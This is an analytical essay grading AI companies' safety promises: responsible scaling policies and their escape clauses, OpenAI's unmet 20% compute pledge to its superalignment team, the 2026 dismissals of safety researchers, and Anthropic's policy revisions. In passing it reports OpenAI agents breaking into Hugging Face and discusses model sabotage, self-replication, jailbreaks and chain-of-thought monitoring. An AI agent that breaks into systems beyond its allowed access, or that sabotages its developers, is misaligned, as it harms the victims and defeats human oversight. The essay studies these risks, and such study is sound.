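Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had developed the idea with METR, gave the most precise estimates of the three in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He thought very good policies, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. That would reduce a 10% risk to 1%. He found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't "responsible", so he had doubts about the name "responsible scaling policy". He thought a lasting global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but that it would have major downsides and was politically unlikely.

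The tenfold figure is based on the assumptions that signs of danger will probably appear before a catastrophe and that companies will then either manage the danger or stop. One reader, commenting on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, called the figure "wild" because much of the variation in possible outcomes comes from how hard the underlying problem is. The objection has some force, since careful companies may succeed with or without a policy if making powerful AI safe is fairly easy. If it is extremely hard, only a long pause helps, so the estimate depends on companies actually pausing for that long.

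Christiano also supported the policies because he believed they would make effective regulation more likely, and he wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it harder. He wanted independent oversight of any change to Anthropic's policy, having found the same weakness that Greenblatt identified fifteen months later.

### Why a careful company might not stop

A strict promise to pause can backfire if only careful companies make it, because they slow down while careless companies move ahead and end up with the most powerful AI. METR therefore suggested an exception. A company could keep going if it believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of reducing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was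 no longer safe, and keep working with governments to limit all developers, including itself.

Karnofsky defended such clauses a year later. His short version was looser and would let a company drop its commitments if a developer not following them came close to building a more capable model. He hoped this was not imminent, because he expected a few companies that had shown interest in if-then commitments to build the best models of the next generation.

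Anthropic's first policy was stricter than METR's proposal. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, and a footnote ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were already as dangerous, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover dangerous rivals, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". After Karnofsky said in an interview that RSPs were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did, a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* compared the two texts. Karnofsky was right about METR's proposal, which included an escape clause in 2023, but Anthropic's first policy came much closer to such a promise.

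An example with invented numbers shows when the reasoning behind these clauses works. Suppose two companies each have a model that could cause a catastrophe, independently of the other's. If the careful company stops, its careless rival goes ahead alone, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful company continues, its own model has a 5% chance of causing one, but staying in the lead may also make the rival safer, perhaps because the rival copies its safeguards or because customers come to expect them. If that lowers the rival's risk to 10%, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%. This is lower than 20%, so the careful company should continue.

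If the rival doesn't change its behavior, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%. The careful company has added four percentage points of risk and should have stopped. To justify continuing, it needs good reason to think that its presence changes what the rival does, as well as evidence that the rival is reckless.

If a company counts only the risk it adds to a rival's, its own safeguards seem to matter less the worse the rival behaves. Suppose the rival's risk of causing a catastrophe is 80%. The careful company could let its own model's risk rise from 5% to 20% and still add only four percentage points (0.20 × 0.20), the same as a 5% risk adds when the rival's risk is 20%. If the rival is certain to cause a catastrophe, the careful company can take any risk and add nothing. Two companies with conditional promises could also each cite the other as a reason to continue, even if each would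 stop once the other did. METR's conditions partly protect against this, because a company that has to tell the authorities its work is unsafe gives them a reason to stop both.

### What the advocates predicted

The promises could work as intended only if companies could measure when a model became dangerous. Hubinger was confident that they could. A commenter objected that testers would need to get as much out of a model as anyone could later with better tools, and METR warned that it might not be possible to build tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, which suggests that Hubinger was too confident.

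Christiano made the only numerical forecast about measurement. He put the probability that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and no such catastrophe had happened, so he was right, with a Brier score below 0.01. The forecast was easy, though, because anyone who thought a catastrophe very unlikely within two years would have scored about as well.

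The case also depended on other companies adopting similar policies. In September 2023 METR called it "realistic to hope" that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It is fair to treat this as an on-record forecast without a probability, because it has a rough deadline and outsiders can check it. It came true in December 2023 if OpenAI's first framework counts as reasonably strong, which it probably does. In City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said only that he hoped competitors would embrace similar policies. Many did, but Amodei had also hoped that companies would improve on one another's policies, and the number of adopters doesn't show whether they did.

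The advocates' statements about legislation were mostly hopes. Hubinger described one way things could go well, which he said he did not necessarily expect to happen by default. In September 2024, Karnofsky gave an "example timeline" in which policymakers might be able to write regulation based on tested if-then commitments "as soon as two or so years from now". California's SB 53 took effect within that time, but it lets companies write their own frameworks, so at best it partly matches what he described. Christiano's belief that voluntary policies would make regulation more likely is a causal claim, as hard to test as Campos's claim that they would do more harm than good. SB 53 is weak evidence for Christiano's view, since it requires companies to publish the kind of document that Anthropic and others had already published voluntarily.

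Finally, a company had to be willing to accept real commercial losses for the sake of safety. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, while customers kept access to older models that had passed their tests. Amodei told the 2023 summit that companies should expect a missed safety deadline to hold up training and products. These were promises and advice. Hubinger's "reasonable chance" of a pause, which led to the Manifold market, was the closest any of the three came to forecasting that a company would accept such losses. There was some evidence that Anthropic's leaders would. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and that the delay had real commercial consequences. But this is his own account,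 and the company had much less to lose then than it did later.

Karnofsky agreed with the pessimists' forecast, writing in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. If a company puts its business ahead of such a promise, that is evidence for his forecast as well as theirs. He disagreed with them about whether the promises were worth making anyway.

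### What is left if no law follows

In early 2025 a reviewer of *RSPs are pauses done right* wrote that the title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about policies enforced by governments, ideally internationally. Hubinger had argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have committed to safety standards and the rest are charging ahead. The reviewer saw no likely way to reach 80% with reasonable policies if powerful AI came soon, and doubted that reaching it would lead to durable regulation in the United States. Hubinger correctly replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan, but this means the plan is incomplete without a law.

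The worst case for the advocates would be that voluntary policies prevented a law by making one look unnecessary, and Christiano's reservations would then apply in full. But leading advocates kept asking for legislation. In November 2024, Amodei said that governments should make safety testing mandatory but needed to be "really careful" about how, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). This counts against the suspicion that companies made promises to avoid rules, although a company can support a law in principle and still oppose particular bills.

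Part of the case for conditional promises would still hold if voluntary policies had no effect on legislation. A company that has written down which safeguards it will need can start building them early. Amodei said in 2023 that several Anthropic teams, including security and interpretability, had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Early preparation works less well once staff learn that the company may move the deadline. Christiano also valued publishing the commitments because it gives outsiders something definite to criticise. Critics could show in 2024 and 2026 that Anthropic had loosened its commitments because they could compare the new text with the old one.

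The promise to pause depends much more on legislation. METR designed its escape clause for a company that continues development while working with governments to limit all developers. Without such limits, there will nearly always be a rival that hasn't stopped, so a company could invoke the clause whenever a pause became expensive. It might still take any precaution that wouldn't make it fall behind, which is close to what Greenblatt expected of companies. SB 53 doesn't change this much, because a company that must follow its own framework can still write an escape clause into that framework.

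## Safety teams and the computing power they were promised

OpenAI's compute pledge of July 2023 was simpler than Anthropic's promise to pause. It had no capability threshold or escape clause, and it didn't depend on what rivals did. OpenAI only had to give its safety team computing power it already controlled. The pledge is therefore a good test of the sceptics' expectation that companies would leave their safety teams short of resources and influence.

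### Two wordings of one pledge

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in the same announcement. In the opening paragraph, it introduces the new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises the same 20%, "over the next four years", to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The opening suggests that the compute was for the new team, and Shapira described it that way that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The later wording could also cover compute for the many other teams that OpenAI expected to contribute.

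Neither wording covers ordinary product safety. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation. Compute spent on teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests therefore shouldn't count towards the 20%, an exclusion that became important a year later.

Leike was pleased with the pledge. He wrote on Twitter that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

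### What 20% could mean

The team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20% it had promised. One source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If OpenAI owed 20% of that each year, it owed 20 units a year and 80 over the four-year term. If it owed 5% each year, it owed 5 units a year and 20 in all. It might also have owed those 20 units on a delayed schedule, with 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. When Leike resigned, about ten months into the term, OpenAI should have supplied about 17 units at 20% a year, about 4 at 5% a year, or less than 1 on the delayed schedule. If it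 had supplied 1 unit by then, it would have been far behind on the first two schedules and slightly ahead on the third.

The pledge also shrinks as a share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. For illustration, the table assumes that OpenAI's total compute triples every year, which is not a measured rate.

| Date | Total compute (units a year) | Share if OpenAI owes 20 units a year | Share if OpenAI owes 5 units a year |
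|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.56% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.74% | 0.19% |
| July 2027 | 8,100 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

On this path OpenAI would have about 7,300 units over the four years, and even the most demanding version of the pledge would take only about 1% of them. If compute doubled each year, it would take just under 4%. These shares are much smaller than the headline "20%" suggests, but the burden would have been heaviest in the first year, when the team was asking for chips. Compute that arrives in the fourth year is also much less useful to a project OpenAI wanted to finish in four years.

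The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Counting those chips would make the starting amount larger, perhaps much larger.

### What the team received

The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. They said the team's regular budget never came close to 20%, and managers routinely turned down its flex requests. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

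This is fairly strong evidence, even though the sources were anonymous. They agreed on the main point and named executives who could have denied it. They also had a reason to stay anonymous, since under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. But the sources were not neutral, because their requests had been repeatedly refused, and nobody has published the budget.

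Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is a first-hand account from someone who gave up his job and his anonymity, but it includes no figure for the computing power his team received. Within days OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

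In 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the Superalignment team got only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and on notes Amodei made while working at OpenAI. Amodei now runs a rival company, but he left OpenAI before the team existed, so the figure can't have come from his notes. It is consistent with what Fortune's sources said two years earlier, although some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

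Whether the 1% to 2% figure shows a breach depends on how the pledge is read. If the figure is a yearly share of the July 2023 compute, the team got a tenth or less of what it was due at 20% a year, and between a fifth and two fifths at 5% a year. On the delayed schedule, it got everything it was due. By 2026 all the chips that OpenAI had in July 2023 were old, so the company could keep the pledge to the letter with outdated machines. In the team's first year, though, getting the oldest chips meant less computing power than getting the same number of average ones.

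The shortage is better established than its cause. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said this cost the team its only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the problems got worse after this, and another said the shortage had been there from the start.

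The sceptics had mostly expected competition to leave safety teams short of computing power. If the November quarrel was the main cause of the shortage, they were right about the outcome and partly wrong about the cause. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" supports their explanation, and so does the source who saw the shortage from the beginning. Neither explanation does much to excuse OpenAI, because a public pledge shouldn't depend on one executive's standing in the company.

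The team did produce research before it closed. In December 2023 it published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. One source said that a lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on X by thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn reported that they now wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about controlling more powerful future ones. This is a defensible research strategy, but it moves away from the problem OpenAI had promised the compute for.

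In summer 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked in the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". This wording was looser than the original pledge, which covered only computing power "secured to date" and was for superintelligence alignment rather than AI safety in general.

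OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for a specific team. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

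OpenAI had a point about the team, since its 2023 announcement had mentioned contributions from many teams. Its case for extending the pledge to all safety work was much weaker, because the announcement had treated the safety of current products as a separate, existing effort. If that work counts, OpenAI could meet the pledge partly with compute it would have used anyway, because a company that sells a chatbot has to test it and filter its answers.

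Altman's wording also makes the pledge larger in one respect, because it no longer limits the 20% to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If compute tripled each year, his wording, taken literally, would have required 540 units a year by July 2026 instead of 20. He was probably abbreviating, but outsiders can't easily hold OpenAI to either version when the two can differ by a factor of 27. Neither the letter nor the post disclosed how much compute OpenAI had supplied so far.

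### The teams that came after

OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most tasks) and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified about this in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the team had worried especially about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve the team. The company offered its members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left.

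The side suing OpenAI chose Campbell as a witness, but her testimony is useful because OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine her. Under their questioning, she acknowledged that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, but added that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also appears to have placed the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024. Fortune's report from May of that year is more reliable on the date because it came out within days of the event.

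OpenAI also reportedly disbanded a team called mission alignment in 2026, but the case against the company doesn't depend on those reports. Closing a team is weak evidence by itself, because fast-growing companies often reorganise and close product teams too. The end of the Superalignment team was significant because OpenAI had set it a four-year goal, and because Leike said publicly why it had struggled.

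### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* cited a Wall Street Journal report naming them as Tomek Korbak, who was on the safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR that summer, when OpenAI let METR's investigators into its offices for six days to study how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

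OpenAI accused the three employees it fired of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. It later cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much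 to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns could be next. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

Both sides say that contact with outside safety organisations was at least part of the reason given, but they disagree about whether that contact broke the rules and whether the stated reason was the real one. OpenAI also said there was a further breach of trust that the researchers had left out of their statements, but it has not explained what the breach was, possibly for legal reasons. For now, the researchers' complaint is more specific than OpenAI's defence, and both sides have an obvious interest in the dispute.

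The simplest accusation, that OpenAI dismissed them for criticising AI development in public, is hard to believe. More than 300 OpenAI employees, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a petition in 2026 asking the US government to pace AI development. In September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. A narrower accusation, that OpenAI punished them for working unusually closely with outside investigators, could still be true.

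Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that most outside commentators were inclined to believe the researchers because of OpenAI's record. He cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Aschenbrenner had been on the Superalignment team, and OpenAI had credited him as a contributor to the announcement that contained the compute pledge. His disputed dismissal makes the later ones more suspicious, but it can't show what the three researchers did.

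In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its safety staff talk openly with the rest of the field. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said this whether or not it was true, so outsiders can learn very little from it. The researchers also asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would require the company to give something up. If it published clear and generous rules, its account of the dismissals would become more believable. Until something like that happens, the dismissals can't be scored as retaliation, but OpenAI has lost three people who were central to its work with outside investigators.

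### Whether the work stopped or moved

A company can close a safety team without stopping the team's work. Shortly after Leike left, OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the change seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. One reasonable argument for the change is that safety researchers who sit with the people training the next model may have more effect on it than a separate group that has to ask for chips. But a separate team has a budget and a leader who can resign in protest, so outsiders can see its decline. In a larger department, a manager can move the same people to product work without anyone outside noticing.

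The dismissals themselves show that OpenAI still employed people to work on alignment in 2026. Two of the three dismissed researchers, Korbak and Balesni, were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Yet when the New Yorker asked, for its investigation, to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Tech Brew quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative was wrong about the staff, but the reply suggests that the subject had less standing at OpenAI than in July 2023.

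Some of the work moved to other companies. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. Both stayed in the field, which is good for alignment research but doesn't mean OpenAI kept its promise.

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also postponed the start of training for its next model. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

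This counts as a miss for anyone who predicted in 2023 that every leading company would sideline its safety staff. Taking engineers off the teams that build the next model slows that work, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have hired a few researchers instead. But the figures come from Anthropic, and without the size of its technical staff they don't show whether 100 people is a large share. Much of the work also protects the business. Anthropic is fixing security flaws and building computing clusters that make it harder to steal its models and methods, which it would want to do even if it cared only about profit. The moves don't show how much compute alignment research gets, and the company can reverse them quickly.

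Competition for staff may explain part of the difference between the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking recruits who had chosen Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to say so to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he wrote, other companies became much more interested in the practice. Such competition could plausibly give a company reason to treat its safety researchers well, and Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits this explanation. But the account flatters Anthropic and comes from its chief executive, and the incentive lasts only while safety researchers are scarce and willing to leave.

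Google DeepMind's safety and alignment work still had its own vice president, Anca Dragan, in 2026, so the function had not disappeared. But her title doesn't show how many people or chips she has, and Google had made no pledge like OpenAI's to compare them with. This evidence is not enough to judge whether the forecast about sidelining came true at Google.

### The grade

For OpenAI, the sceptics' general expectation came true within a year. The team got far less than the promised 20%, lost its leaders and closed. The sceptics' expectation can't be given a Brier score, because nobody put a dated probability on the compute pledge in advance. Greenblatt's remark that companies would give safety only a small or moderate share of their resources fits what happened, but he made it eight months after the team closed.

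The pledge's grade is "weakened" because in 2024 OpenAI widened it from superintelligence alignment to all safety work. If it was a promise to the team, it was broken, since the team never received the compute and no longer exists. On the most lenient reading, it remains untested until July 2027.

OpenAI could settle the remaining dispute by publishing how much compute it had secured on 5 July 2023, including chips on order, and how much its alignment projects have used in each quarter since. It would also need to list the projects, so that readers could exclude ordinary product safety, and the types of chip, because older chips do less work per hour. If the totals are commercially sensitive, an outside auditor could check them and publish only the percentage. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year, the company will have about 3,500 units between December 2026 and July 2027. Even if it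 had supplied nothing so far, it could keep the lenient version of its promise with 20 of those units, or about 0.6%.

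## How the safety frameworks were revised

Revisions to the safety frameworks are easier to check than OpenAI's compute pledge was, because the companies publish each new version and anyone can compare it with the last. By November 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both replaced their first frameworks. The pessimists had predicted that the companies would commit to less in the new versions than in the old ones.

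The pessimists were right that companies would loosen their frameworks, but a looser framework isn't always more dangerous. Dropping a useless rule reduces a company's obligations without making anyone worse off. Timing also matters, because a company's motives are less obvious when it drops a rule years before the rule could apply than when it does so the week before.

### Anthropic's revisions up to 2025

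In its first policy, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. The October 2024 rewrite kept what the company called "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). But Anthropic loosened many of the rules for deciding when the commitment applied.

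Under Anthropic's 2023 framework, a model with some ability to copy itself and keep running without human help would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. From October 2024, such a model would trigger only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one at all, and no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger, and dropped the sixfold margin between the warning and the danger point.

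Anthropic had already missed some of these requirements. It admitted in a list of shortfalls published with the rewrite that it hadn't designed its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold margin. It had also run some tests without basic ways of getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the resulting risk was minimal.

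Abolishing the margin was probably a repair, although it looks bad that Anthropic did so just after missing it. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence, and a rule that can't be followed gives no protection. The replacement required only "informal estimates" of how much a model might improve, which outsiders can hardly show to be inadequate. Campos had complained about this weakness a year earlier.

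Other parts of the revision added requirements. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It also committed to reporting on what its models could do and how well its safeguards worked, with criticism from inside the company and advice from outside experts.

On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its promise to work out the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. That promise had required it to have the ASL-4 tests ready before it developed an ASL-3 model. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, reasoning that dangerous abilities don't fall into distinct levels. But the revision also added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, which made the policy more specific about some later dangers.

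Anthropic recorded the dropped promise in the log inside the policy document, but the summary on its website described the new promise without mentioning the old one, so someone who read only the summary would not have known that a promise had been removed. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the change in May 2025. Anthropic's later account was also more favorable to the company than its log. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined and had "hoped" to develop them in more detail later, although it had made a commitment, at least for the tests.

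On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people getting unguarded access to a model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

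The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief who publishes the weights can also give many people access. Of all Anthropic's changes before 2026, this one is the most directly connected to safety, because it lowered the standard for a safeguard the company was about to use. Outsiders can't tell how much difference it made in practice, since nobody knows what Anthropic would have built under the old wording.

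The commitment to pause had also weakened by then. In the spring 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that don't exist yet. A pause would meet that commitment, but lesser measures might too. Anthropic kept the sentence in May.

### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to one of its remaining thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this ability out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models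 with aims of their own and explaining how it had reduced them.

Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the obligation. It no longer had to show that it had met a standard. The change saved it little work, because it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same ground.

The larger change was structural. Anthropic previously set out which safeguards it would need at each level of danger. In version 3.0, it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises the four dangers the policy covers.

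| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training get serious help with chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither individual users nor small teams become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Expert teams get help with weapons far worse than any past catastrophe | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Protections that hold against well-funded attackers, with security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4 |
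| AI systems with wide access carry out sabotage | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal testing for jailbreaks, and outside review of its reports | A strong argument that neither states, insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

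RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights by the attackers it can stop, and Level 4 would protect them from theft by states. Anthropic's old policy required security of that kind at its higher thresholds, unless the company used its escape clause. It is now only a recommendation. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals lacked them, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen only if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

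Anthropic still commits to pausing in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress (at the pace of 2018 to 2024) into one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. It would then delay its work until it could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

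So Anthropic will stop if it is far ahead, or if everyone else is careful. Neither condition holds in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation that worried the pessimists. Anthropic would also need to know a lot about competitors' unreleased models to tell whether either condition holds, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack this information.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that posed significant extra risk. In these reports, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must disclose when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, and Anthropic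 must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as "hard commitments". Anthropic has met some of them, including one almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Version 3.0 also requires an outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers models at the highest capability level and the public version leaves out important information.

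Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was the worry that if a careful company stopped, careless ones would take the lead. It also said that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that some later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. RAND, for example, describes its own highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to pass, but said it decided against this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

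### After version 3.0

The changes since February 2026 have been smaller, and some have made the policy stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the threshold for AI research referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, and that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later in April, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This answered part of the criticism that nobody outside the company's management could insist on scrutiny. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it said now better tracked the threat it had in mind. It published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for AI research among the recent changes.

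*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, in which it announced that it had met that threshold. The company based this on how quickly its work was advancing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on the demonstrated abilities of its current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

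METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had seen the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

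The threshold matters for judging version 3.0 because it is close to one from the old policy. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had used the same measure, two years of progress in one year, for the higher of its two AI research thresholds. Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that level. He saw no plausible way to provide it within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. The condition for a very expensive pause therefore seems to have been met eight and a half months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February.

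There are two reasons to be cautious about this. The current threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed, whereas the old one concerned what a model could already do. Anthropic might also have been slower to declare that it had crossed the threshold under the old policy, because the consequences would have been so large.

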